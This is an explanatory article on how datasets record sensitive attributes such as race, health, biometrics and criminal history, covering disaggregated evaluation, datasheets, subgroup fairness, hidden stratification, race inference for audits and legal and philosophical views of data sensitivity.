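# Sensitive attributes in datasets: how race, health, biometric and criminal-history data are recorded, and the ethics of recording them

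## Why datasets about people record race, health and similar attributes

A dataset about people is usually a table of facts about many individuals. Each row stands for one person, or for one event in a person's life, like a hospital visit. Each column holds one attribute, such as age, postcode, blood pressure, race or past convictions. Hospitals, banks, police forces and researchers keep these tables, and many now also use them to build machine-learning systems, which find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones.

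Sensitive attributes, such as an illness or a criminal record, are those that can do a person particular harm if the wrong people see or use them. People disagree about which attributes belong on the list. Often an organisation records them because it can't do its job otherwise. A hospital has to know what is wrong with its patients, and a border agency that checks fingerprints has to keep fingerprints.

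Race is a harder case, since few tasks strictly require it. People usually record it to find out whether something works worse for one group than for another. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that the US Food and Drug Administration requires drug trials to report their results separately by race, gender and age, which is impossible unless the data include those attributes. Comparing how well prediction software works for different groups of people requires them too.

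### Training, testing and counting errors

A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, sometimes billions. Suppose one column of a table records an outcome that someone wants to predict. During training, software feeds the model the other attributes in a row, compares the model's output with the recorded outcome, and adjusts the numbers to bring the output closer to that outcome. It repeats this for all the rows set aside for training, called the training data.

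A model can do very well on rows it has trained on and badly on new ones, so developers hold back part of the table as test data. Ciston (2025), in a field guide to machine-learning datasets, compares the training data to a student's study guide and the test data to the final exam. The share held back varies. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) started with 425,087 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department and kept 376,211 after removing records with missing values or implausible vital signs. They trained models on 70% of the remaining visits to predict which patients the hospital would admit, and tested them on the other 30%.

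In an invented example, a hospital trains a model to flag arriving patients who need urgent care. It tests the model on 100 past visits for which staff know, from what happened later, who needed urgent care. Eighty of the patients belong to group A and twenty to group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the test data | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Needed urgent care | 20 | 5 | 25 |
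| Needed it, but the model missed them | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Did not need urgent care | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Did not need it, but the model flagged them | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% | 16% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 75% | 87% |

The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses. Here the model missed 4 of the 25 patients who needed urgent care, or 16%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, here 9 of 75, or 12%. Accuracy is the share of all patients the model got right.

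Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, assume that wrongly sending a patient home can do more harm than wrongly admitting one. Too many false alarms also do harm, but to everyone in the waiting room, because they crowd the department.

The right-hand column shows that the hospital's model is right 87% of the time overall and misses about one urgent patient in six. But it misses urgent patients in group B four times as often as those in group A. The overall figures mostly reflect the results for group A, which includes four out of every five patients. Measuring a system's errors separately for each group is called disaggregated evaluation. Barocas and colleagues give a starker example of a system with 90% overall accuracy that is right about all 90 people in one group and wrong about all 10 in another.

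Barocas and colleagues describe a test of five commercial speech-recognition systems, all of which got many more words wrong for Black speakers than for white ones.

Group B's 40% in the invented table rests on five patients, so the rate would have been 20% if the model had caught one more of them. Barocas and colleagues argue that real evaluations need roughly balanced groups, with enough people in each, to support firm conclusions about the people a system will be used on in future, and that such test data is hard to assemble. They think most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations are best read as exploratory.

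### Datasheets for Datasets

The people who build a dataset are often not the people who use it. Someone who downloads a table of 300,000 hospital visits may not know who the patients were, how anyone decided which group they belonged to, or whether the patients knew about it. The best-known proposal for fixing this is *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020), first posted as a draft in March 2018 and published in final form in 2021. It borrows an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Dataset creators would similarly answer a set of questions in writing, from why they made the dataset to who will maintain it. The paper advises them to read the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change the plan. It also opposes automating the answers, because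 the questions are partly meant to make creators stop and think.

Two of the questions bear directly on race, health and the rest. One is whether the dataset identifies any subpopulations, meaning groups of people who share some attribute such as age or gender. If it does, the creators should explain how they identified the groups and what share of the dataset each one makes up. The other is whether the dataset contains data "that might be considered sensitive in any way". The examples cover a lot of ground:

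- race or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, union membership and sexual orientation
- a person's location
- health and financial data
- genetic and biometric data (measurements of the body, such as fingerprints)
- government identifiers such as social security numbers
- criminal history

The subpopulation question tells users which groups are in the data, so they can judge whether it suits the job. A dataset with almost no patients over 70 is a poor basis for a tool in a hospital that treats many of them. Gebru and colleagues compare this to medicine, where trials that lacked diversity led to drugs that were more dangerous and less effective for some age, sex and racial groups.

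*Datasheets for Datasets* includes a question about sensitive data to get creators to think about privacy and be open about it, and to bring out facts that matter under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and similar laws. An earlier draft asked directly whether the dataset complied with regulations. After lawyers commented, this was replaced with factual questions so that creators would not have to make legal judgments. A separate section on law and ethics was also removed because product teams at two technology companies tended to skip it. The question about sensitive data therefore appears among routine ones about missing values and the number of rows. It asks for a description only, leaving creators to decide whether the data should be there at all.

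A description can still tell a user a lot. The 2020 version of the paper includes an example datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 photographs of faces from online news that researchers released in 2007 for work on face recognition. At first the dataset had no information about groups. Later, other researchers paid online workers to judge the age, gender and race of the person in each photograph, with three workers per image. By their judgments, 77.5% of the people were male and 83.5% were White. Only 1.57% were 20 or younger, so anyone planning a face-recognition system for a school could see that the dataset was a poor fit.

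The answer to the other question, about sensitive data, is less impressive. Gebru and colleagues replied that the dataset held nothing confidential, since everything in it came from news stories. But data can be sensitive without being confidential. A photograph of a named person's face can indicate their race whether or not a newspaper has printed it, and two questions earlier the same datasheet gives the racial breakdown that the workers had judged from those faces. If the people who wrote the question made this mistake, other dataset creators probably will too.

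The format caught on to some extent. Microsoft, Google and IBM ran internal pilots, and it inspired follow-ups such as *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022), which describes shorter summaries developed with 12 teams at a large technology company. But Ciston warns that many datasets have no datasheet and that many datasheets are incomplete. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reviewed the research on documentation and reached a similar conclusion. One study in that review found that fewer than one in five model cards, the equivalent documents for models, had anything in the section on risks, limitations and biases.

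Even careful documentation can't always reveal bias. The final text of *Datasheets for Datasets* acknowledges that finding bias often takes demographic labels for individuals, which creators may not have because of those individuals' privacy. Sometimes totals for the whole dataset are available instead. The 2020 version gives the example of a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, for which demographic figures exist for the workforce as a whole but not for each employee. Such totals are enough to answer the datasheet's question about subpopulations, but not for a disaggregated evaluation, which has to match each person's group with the system's output for that person.

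### A hospital decides whether to keep the race column

Suppose a hospital wants to build the urgent-care model from the invented table. Its staff already do this job, called triage, by hand, sorting patients on arrival by how urgently they need care. The hospital has ten years of visits on file, and each record includes the patient's race. The data team wants to keep that column, but the privacy officer wants to delete it before the file is sent anywhere.

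A data team can justify recording an attribute such as race by pointing to what it has revealed in other datasets. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) covers 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Nurses there sorted patients with a five-level scale that most US emergency departments use. The study compared each patient's level with the care the patient went on to receive. Patients counted as undertriaged, meaning rated less urgent than they were, if, for example, nurses had put them in a middle category but they then needed a life-saving intervention. Nurses put only 65.9% of the patients who turned out to need critical care in the top two levels, a false negative rate of about 34%.

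Then the researchers split the results by race. By the study's counts, undertriage occurred in about 4.0% of Black patients' visits and 3.1% of White patients' visits. After adjustment for age, sex, neighbourhood, vital signs, hospital and other factors, Black patients still had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage. These were nurses' decisions rather than a model's, and the scale has had a new version since. But the researchers could see the gap only because the health records included race.

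Recording these attributes can also help fix models that perform worse for some groups. Lett and colleagues trained models to predict emergency admissions with a method designed to lower the worst false negative rate among groups defined by both race and gender. On data from one Boston hospital, the average false negative rate across these groups fell from 14.2% to 12.5%, and overall performance barely changed. The method requires each patient's race and gender during training.

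Recording patients' race to check a model doesn't mean the model should use race as an input when it makes predictions. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* reports growing scrutiny of using race as an input because of evidence that it can create or worsen health inequities. Licoppe and colleagues compared models with and without race and found that both were right 76.8% of the time. Yet adding race raised the average predicted chance of admission by 1.9 percentage points for White patients, and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. In the records behind the models, 43.4% of White patients' visits ended in admission, against 28.6% for Black patients and 25.0% for Hispanic patients. Part of that gap may reflect how ill people were and part may reflect how staff treated them, and the race column alone can't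 separate the two.

So the hospital could keep race out of the model and use it only for checks. The privacy officer's worry would remain, because the hospital would still have a file listing people's race next to their illnesses. A thief or a careless employee could pass it on, and so could future managers with different ideas about its purpose. Removing the names helps less than it seems to because, as Ciston notes, combining an anonymous dataset with others can reveal who is in it.

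Datasets also tend to gain sensitive attributes over time, because each new check for disparities adds another fact about every patient. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues, 2026) examined children's behavioural-health visits to 15 US emergency departments. Undertriage was more likely for Black and Hispanic children than for White children, and also for children who preferred Spanish to English. To check for both disparities, a hospital would need to record each patient's preferred language as well as their race and ethnicity.

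If the hospital deletes the column, its staff will get a single false negative rate for all patients, like the 16% in the invented table. They won't be able to split it by race unless they guess patients' race from something else, such as names or addresses. If the hospital keeps the column, it puts patients at risk of a leak. Some patients may not want the check at all, even one meant to help their own group. Barocas and colleagues say this raises the question of who gets to decide whether an evaluation takes place.

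## How a dataset divides people into groups

A race column is only one way to divide patients into groups, or subpopulations. The simplest groups are defined by a single column, like women or people over 70. Combining two or more columns gives smaller groups, like women over 70, which researchers call intersectional. Other groups share something important that no column records. A check that covers only single columns can miss serious problems in the other two kinds of group.

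### How quickly combinations run out of people

Suppose a hospital records sex (two values), race (six), age (five bands) and whether the patient has a disability. That makes 2 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 120 combinations, or cells. If 10,000 records were spread evenly across the cells, each would hold about 83.

They don't spread evenly. Take a racial group that makes up 1% of the patients, which is 100 people. Half of them are women, which leaves 50. A fifth of those are in a given age band, which leaves 10, and a tenth of those have a disability, which leaves one. (This assumes the attributes are unrelated. Disability is more common in old age, so the real number might be three or four in the oldest band and none in the youngest.)

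With one person in the cell, the model's accuracy for that group is either 0% or 100%. The false negative rate is even harder to measure because it counts only patients who needed urgent care, a quarter of the total in the invented table. The hospital would need about 4 million records to find 100 such patients in this cell. Sax and colleagues needed 21 emergency departments to collect roughly that many records.

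Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of possible groups, so twenty attributes produce more than a million. Researchers often merge or delete the smallest groups, which leaves those people out of the check.

Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that this "exploding subgroup" problem is serious only in the abstract, because a real check needs only the groups that matter for its purpose. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw needed only two races and two genders to make her point when she introduced the idea of intersectionality. An auditor checking whether a system breaks the law can likewise use only the attributes the law protects. This is good advice when someone already suspects which combination of attributes has a problem, but it doesn't help much with combinations nobody has thought of, and it can't add people to a combination that has only one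 person in the dataset.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Checking each attribute separately isn't enough. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example. Half the people in a population are black and half are white, half are men and half are women, and race and gender are unrelated. A system flags every black man and every white woman, and nobody else.

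| Share flagged | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Black and white together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor finds that a system flags 50% of black people and 50% of white people, and also 50% of men and 50% of women. Yet the system flags everyone in two of the four combined groups, such as black men and white women, and no one in the other two. This pattern is called fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing voting districts to produce a chosen result, although it can arise without anyone intending it.

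With two attributes, an auditor can print the table. With many, the auditor has to search, and Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is essentially the same task as training a model. The auditor tries to predict the system's decisions from the sensitive attributes alone. In the example, neither race nor gender alone predicts the decisions better than a coin toss. But the rule "flagged if a black man, otherwise not" is right about three of the four cells, which shows that the system treats black men differently. When there are many attributes, no fast method can be expected to find the worst-treated group every time, though ordinary training methods often do well in practice.

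An auditor also cannot require equal error rates for every possible group, because any imperfect system has a 100% error rate on the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong. The groups therefore have to be defined by a fairly simple rule based on the sensitive attributes.

Kearns and colleagues also weight each gap by the size of the group. For false positives, they multiply the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate by the share of the population who are in the group and don't have the outcome. If that share is a tenth, a 26-point gap scores 0.026. They weight by size because nobody can estimate a rate reliably from a handful of people. But if the auditor accepts any score up to 0.005, a group that makes up less than 0.5% of the population always passes, even if the system flags every member. The test therefore doesn't protect the woman alone in her cell, and "fair to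 all subgroups" covers only groups above a minimum size.

The example is artificial, so Kearns, Neel and colleagues' *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) looked for the same pattern in four real datasets of between 396 and 2,053 records each. The researchers trained one set of models to equalise false positive rates on each sensitive attribute separately, and another to equalise them across many combined groups. On three datasets, the first set treated combined groups much less equally than the second. On the fourth, about law students and the bar exam, the first set treated combined groups nearly as equally as the second.

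Equalising across combinations made the predictions somewhat less accurate. On a dataset used to predict which US communities have high violent crime, the worst group's score fell from 0.026 to under 0.005, while the share of wrong predictions rose from 12% to 16%. The researchers measured this on the same records they had trained on, so the exact numbers may not carry over to new data. Still, the models came from ordinary methods, and nobody had introduced the problem deliberately.

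### Groups that no column names

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a dataset of chest X-rays that had no column for the group that mattered most. The dataset has 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions, including a collapsed lung. A model trained on it had an AUC of 0.87 for collapsed lungs. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

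A radiologist then reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Oakden-Rayner, himself a radiologist, labelled the collapsed lungs in the test data by whether a drain was visible. The model's AUC was 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflected them. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, so the tool could help only those without one, whose condition can be fatal if untreated.

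Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unrecognised subsets of cases on which a model may do much worse. They found it in subsets that were rare, poorly labelled or marked by subtle signs, and in those where the model could rely on a coincidence like the drain. A model for hip fractures missed 1.9% of 643 fractures overall but 10% of the subtle ones, which is about four of only 38.

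A group is hidden when the dataset has no column that identifies its members. Once Oakden-Rayner added the drain labels, the group was no longer hidden. Black patients are a hidden group in a hospital file without a race column.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such groups. Experts can list the subsets in advance and label them all, which is slow and limited by what the experts think of. Someone can study the errors, as the radiologist did, and hope to spot a pattern. Or software can group similar cases into clusters and compare their error rates. On the chest X-rays, a simple clustering program produced one cluster with many errors, in which 17% of cases had drains, and one with few errors, in which 84% did. On a set of bone X-rays, the same program barely separated the subsets.

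Later clustering methods are better but still miss many groups. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built 1,235 test cases, each with a model that did badly on a group the researchers had chosen. Their method, also called Domino, uses a model trained to give similar images, and the words describing them, similar lists of numbers. It then clusters similar images on which the tested model makes similar mistakes, and picks a phrase to describe each cluster. It found the chosen group in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

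*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that does better by using more information. It starts from a model that first predicts concepts a person would recognise, like "blonde hair", and then uses them to reach its final answer. The method groups the model's mistakes by the concepts involved. A method's score is the share of the ten most typical images in each cluster that belong to the known group. Across four datasets, the new method's average scores ranged from 78% to 100%, against 41% to 86% for Domino. But it needs a list of concepts that covers whatever is going wrong, so in effect someone has to supply extra columns to make up for the missing one.

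A cluster also isn't much use until a person can say what its images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students clusters of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, and asked them to describe where it failed. They tested each description on a sample of matching photographs and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy there was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual. The descriptions were correct 73% of the time for Domino's clusters, 49% for those of another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% when students saw a random selection of the model's mistakes.

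Even when at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a cluster fitted a student's description, the description was right only 60% of the time. The software picks out the model's failures, so a cluster might consist entirely of photographs of broccoli on pizza even if the model handles most such photographs well. Three students described each cluster, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the clusters.

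Hidden groups in the medical images studied so far have mostly not been unlabeled racial or age groups. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of Domino to chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. In the X-rays, it found groups for which the model was right less than 60% of the time, compared with around 90% for most groups. Splitting the same X-rays by 20 recorded attributes, including sex and age, revealed no group that scored that low, and the low-scoring groups didn't correspond to sex, age or ethnicity.

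Some of that difference may come from the method. In the skin data, the worst group had 721 harmless lesions and 17 cancers, and the model classified 5% of them correctly. The software sorts images partly by the model's own output, so this group could be little more than the images the model wrongly flagged, which would be useful to know but would not identify a type of patient.

Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, propose training on hidden clusters instead of demographic groups. They tested this with six existing methods for making models fairer, on skin photographs and breast X-rays. With the best method, the average AUC gap between the best-served and worst-served demographic groups fell from 0.082 to 0.067, although the training never used anyone's sex, age or skin type. The gap shrank for five of the six methods and grew for the other.

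They also offer a proof that doing well on the worst cluster guarantees doing well on every demographic group, but it assumes that each demographic group is made up of whole clusters. Their own results contradict that assumption, since one cluster of skin images is 49% male and 51% female. The method improved results in these tests, but it isn't guaranteed to do so elsewhere. The researchers could measure the improvement only because the test data recorded sex, age and skin type. A hospital that deleted those columns could still train a model this way, but it couldn't check whether the training had worked.

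*Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that methods for protecting a model's worst-served group typically assume that someone can already define the groups. The paper proposes another way of finding hidden groups in medical images.

### Who decides which group a person is in

Group labels in a dataset come from self-report, ascription or inference. In self-report, people state their own group, usually by choosing from a list. In ascription, someone else assigns it after looking at the person, an image or a file, as paid workers did for Labeled Faces in the Wild. In inference, a statistical method estimates it from other data. The table summarizes Andrus and Villeneuve's comparison of the three methods in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022).

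| | Self-report | Ascription | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probably the highest | Much lower; some attributes are impossible to see | Riskiest when used alone |
| Missing answers | Many, because people decline | Few | Few |
| Cost | Explaining the purpose, and possible legal risk | High for large datasets, since people do the labelling | Low |
| Person's control | They know about it and can refuse | None, and they may never find out | None, and they may never find out |

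Whether self-report is accurate depends on what the label is for. A shop guard who follows people he takes to be Roma acts on his impression, whatever those people would write on a form. Andrus and Villeneuve accept that ascription, in which someone else assigns the label, can produce small, good test sets where discrimination depends on how people look to others. Judging race from photographs has its own problems, and a labeller cannot tell an attribute like sexuality from a photograph of a face.

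Labels also go out of date at different rates. Wang notes that age changes predictably, gender changes unpredictably, and race usually stays the same but can depend on the context. A hospital can update an age recorded five years ago by adding five, but it has no similar rule for gender, so copying both from an old file introduces different kinds of error.

Missing answers matter most when the people who don't answer differ from those who do. If group B patients who have had bad experiences at the hospital are the most likely to leave the question blank, the measured gap will be smaller than the real one. Sometimes the organisation leaves the field blank. Andrus and Villeneuve recall that early in the Covid-19 pandemic the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but most local and state data collection often left it out. This largely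 hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were, until data collection and methods of inferring race improved.

Asking people for sensitive attributes can be awkward for organisations, because people wonder what the data is for. Ascribing or inferring the attributes avoids this, at least until people find out, as they did when Facebook was inferring users' "ethnic affinity". Inference is still very common because it is cheap and because, as Andrus and Villeneuve point out, the law in many fields forbids asking people for a sensitive attribute but does not forbid using it to look for discrimination.

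### Guessing race from a surname and an address

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes how US credit card and car loan companies had to show that they did not discriminate by race, but could ask applicants their race only as a voluntary question for compliance checks. The federal consumer finance regulator instead estimated race from a person's surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method supported a $98 million fine against a large car lender, and much debate followed about whether it exaggerates racial gaps.

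BISG works like this, in a simplified case with two groups:

1. Look up the surname in census tables. Suppose that 60% of people with this name are in group A and 40% in group B.
2. Look up the address. From census counts, work out what share of all group A members live in this neighbourhood, and what share of all group B members do. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000 for A and 3 in 10,000 for B, so the address is three times as likely for B.
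3. Multiply. For A, 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. For B, 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.
4. Divide each result by their total, 1.8, so that the two add up to 100%. The estimate is one third A and two thirds B.

A neighbourhood can be mostly A even if members of B are three times as likely as members of A to live there. If B is a tenth of the whole population and A is the rest, the neighbourhood has 3 B residents for every 9 A residents, so three quarters of its residents are A. The method compares where each group lives because the surname figures already reflect how big the groups are. Using the neighbourhood's racial mix directly would count group size twice.

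Multiplying the two pieces of evidence is valid only if surname and address are independent within each group. For example, A members with this surname must be as likely to live in the neighbourhood as other A members. This assumption can easily fail among families and migrant communities, because people who share a surname often live near each other. Suppose A members with this surname are three times as likely to live there as other A members, and nothing changes for B. A's figure then triples to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.2, so the estimate becomes 60% A.

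### What goes wrong when an auditor rounds

An estimate of two thirds B describes a group of people, so among 300 applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood, about 200 should be from B and 100 from A. But auditors often want one label per person, so they round and label all 300 as B. The mistakes aren't random, because the address that decides the label also tends to go with income, and income affects who gets a loan. They therefore may not simply make the gap between the groups look smaller, as random mistakes would.

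Chen and colleagues give an example with two neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The lender approves everybody in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who has only addresses assigns everyone to the majority group in their neighbourhood. This labels the whole rich neighbourhood A and the whole poor one B, so the measured gap is 100 points.

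Chen and colleagues propose weighting instead. Each applicant in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B, and each applicant in the poor one counts as 0.3 of an A and 0.7 of a B. Here that gives exactly 40 points, but only because the lender treats neighbours alike. The table adds two other lenders with the same applicants. The first, an invented case, favours A. It approves 90% of A and 50% of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 40% and 20% in the poor one. The second, taken from the paper, favours B. It approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the poor one.

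| Approval gap in favour of A, in points | True | Rounded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender treats neighbours alike | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Lender favours A over B neighbours | 46 | 52 | 21 |
| Lender favours B over A neighbours | 10 | 46 | 18 |

For the lender that favours A, weighting shrinks the measured gap by more than half. It splits each neighbourhood's approvals between the groups in proportion to their numbers, which hides the fact that A applicants did better than B applicants in the same neighbourhood. An auditor looking for discrimination would most want to know about that difference.

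Chen and colleagues studied about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had stated their race. They compared the actual gaps in approval rates between racial groups with gaps estimated from location alone. (The public data leaves out surnames, so this wasn't the full BISG method.) Rounding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, mainly because it underestimated the approval rates of Black and Hispanic applicants. Weighting understated the gaps.

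An auditor can label only the people whose estimated probability of belonging to a group passes a threshold, and drop the rest. A 50% threshold dropped 6.5% of applicants. Raising it to 90% dropped 63% and overstated the gap in approval rates by more. The Black and Hispanic applicants who remained were those living in the most segregated areas, where approval rates were lower.

The true figure doesn't always lie between the two methods' estimates. In the table, it does for the lender that favours A, but both estimates are too high for the lender that favours B. Weighting is reliable when the lender's decision depends only on facts that the auditor also uses to estimate race, since two applicants with the same facts then get the same decision whatever their race. This can hold for software with a known list of inputs, but it probably won't hold for a loan officer who meets the applicants.

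### Estimating a group's share without labelling anyone

An auditor can measure a gap in approval rates between racial groups without knowing any individual's race. They only need to know what share of approved applicants and what share of rejected applicants are from group B. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the task as what statisticians call quantification, which estimates how common a group is in a set of people without trying to classify each person correctly.

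A simple version starts with an unreliable guesser and corrects its count. Suppose that, in tests on a smaller set of people whose group is known, the guesser labels 80% of B members as B, but also 20% of A members. It then labels 38 of 100 approved applicants as B. If the true number is *x*, then 0.8*x* + 0.2(100 − *x*) = 38, so *x* is 30. Among 100 rejected applicants it labels 62 as B, and the same calculation gives 70. So the lender approved 30 of 100 B applicants and 70 of 100 A applicants, a gap of 40 points. The uncorrected guesses would have given a gap of 24 points.

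Fabris and colleagues compared several quantification methods with rounding and weighting. Their experiments changed the data in five ways that an auditor might encounter, such as making the mix of people differ from the mix in the guesser's training data. The quantification methods measured the approval gap more accurately. Two of them measured the gap accurately but were poor at guessing any one person's group. This answers part of the privacy officer's worry, because a thief who stole such a tool would learn little about a particular patient.

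The correction depends on a reasonably accurate guesser. In the example, the auditor divides by 0.6, the difference between 80% and 20%, which magnifies any chance error in the count about 1.7 times. If the guesser labelled 55% of B members and 45% of A members as B, the auditor would divide by 0.1 and magnify the error tenfold. Fabris and colleagues cite earlier work which found that no method can estimate the gap reliably when the available data contains little information about either the group or the decision.

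Someone also has to collect the smaller set of data on people whose group is known, and self-report is the best source for it. The hospital could delete the race column from its main file and still check its model, if enough patients agreed to answer a separate survey. But it could no longer use the training method that Lett and colleagues tested, which needs the column.

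## What makes an attribute sensitive

A hospital's data team and its privacy officer might agree that race is sensitive but disagree about postcodes or how each patient paid. EU law settles such questions mostly with a fixed list of categories. The legal scholar Daniel Solove would judge sensitivity by the harm someone could do with the data, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum by the setting in which people gave the information.

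### Personal, protected and sensitive

Andrus and Villeneuve observe that researchers who study fair algorithms use "protected", "sensitive" and "demographic" more or less interchangeably for whichever column they want to compare groups by. The words have different meanings in law.

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A shoe size next to a customer's name is personal data, though hardly sensitive. The share of a city's residents who have diabetes is health information, but it isn't personal data because it doesn't relate to any identifiable person.

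A protected characteristic is one on which anti-discrimination law forbids unequal treatment. These laws mainly restrict decisions. A landlord usually knows a tenant's sex, but may not turn the tenant away because of it. A sensitive attribute can do harm just by becoming known, so data protection law also restricts collecting and storing it.

*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) compares the attributes protected by eight sources: six human rights charters and declarations, US fair lending rules and EU fair hiring rules. The table shows the paper's findings alongside the "special categories" of data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR and the examples in the datasheet's question about sensitive data.

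| Attribute | GDPR Article 9 | Anti-discrimination sources (of eight) | Datasheet's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | All eight | Yes |
| Health | Yes | Five, as disability | Yes |
| Sex | No | Seven; the other lists gender | No |
| Age | No | Four | No |
| Union membership | Yes | None | Yes |
| Bank balance | No | Five, as property, wealth or similar | Yes |
| Location | No | None | Yes |
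| Criminal record | No, but a separate article covers it | None | Yes |

Race is the only attribute with an unqualified yes in every column. Sex and age are protected but are not special category data, although Article 9 does cover a person's sex life and sexual orientation. This may be because strangers can usually see a person's sex and rough age, which leaves little to keep secret, but the same is often true of race. The datasheet mentions age and gender, but as examples of subpopulations. Article 9 also covers union membership, which none of the eight sources names, although labour law in many countries protects union members separately.

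### A fixed list

The Irish regulator, in the Data Protection Commission's *Special Category Data*, sets out the Article 9 list under seven headings:

- racial or ethnic origin
- political opinions
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership
- genetic data, and biometric data that someone uses to identify a particular person
- health
- sex life or sexual orientation

Using any of the listed attributes is illegal unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The main advantage of a list is that a clerk can check a table against it column by column, without guessing how the data will be used years later.

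Article 9 doesn't mention immigration status. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that in the United States, a person's immigration papers can decide whether the authorities detain and deport them. Article 9 also lists union membership but not finances, though most people would rather show a stranger their union card than their bank statement. Solove (2024) argues in *Data Is What Data Does* that the categories of sensitive data are arbitrary, lack a coherent theory, and have borders too blurry to be useful.

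The GDPR's list of sensitive data may not be entirely arbitrary. Its preamble describes some data as particularly sensitive by nature because using them could put people's fundamental rights at serious risk. The list is therefore a guess, made in advance, about which facts tend to lead to harm, and it can be reasonable overall but wrong about a particular person.

### The harm that use can do

Solove thinks the law should look at harm and risk directly instead of guessing at them. In his view, nobody can tell from the data alone how much protection it needs, because that depends on what people do with it.

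A home address is close to public for most people, but for someone hiding from a violent ex-partner it may be the most dangerous fact in the file. A fixed list of sensitive attributes has to treat the two addresses alike, while a rule based on harm can treat them differently. Such a rule can also distinguish between an auditor and a thief who each have a hospital's race data.

A hospital deciding whether to keep a column doesn't know who will hold the file later. The organisation that estimates the risk of harm is also usually the one that wants the data, so it has a reason to estimate low. And some wrongs are hard to describe as harm. Suppose a hospital clerk reads a neighbour's psychiatric notes out of curiosity, tells nobody and never acts on them. The neighbour is no worse off in any way they could notice, yet most people would say the clerk wronged them. Someone who defines sensitivity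 by harm can reply that the intrusion is itself a harm, but a regulator can't measure harm in that sense.

### The setting in which people gave the information

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out at length in *Privacy in Context* (2010), easily handles the case of the curious clerk. It holds that each social setting has its own norms about how information should move. Describing a movement of information requires stating five things: whom the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. Changing any of the five can break a norm, even if the information stays the same.

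A patient tells a triage nurse, in confidence, that she takes medicine for epilepsy. The nurse tells the doctor, as the patient expects. If the nurse tells the patient's employer, the nurse violates the patient's privacy, even if the patient keeps her job, because the recipient and the terms have changed. On this view, asking whether epilepsy is sensitive is at best incomplete, because the question leaves out who receives the information and on what terms.

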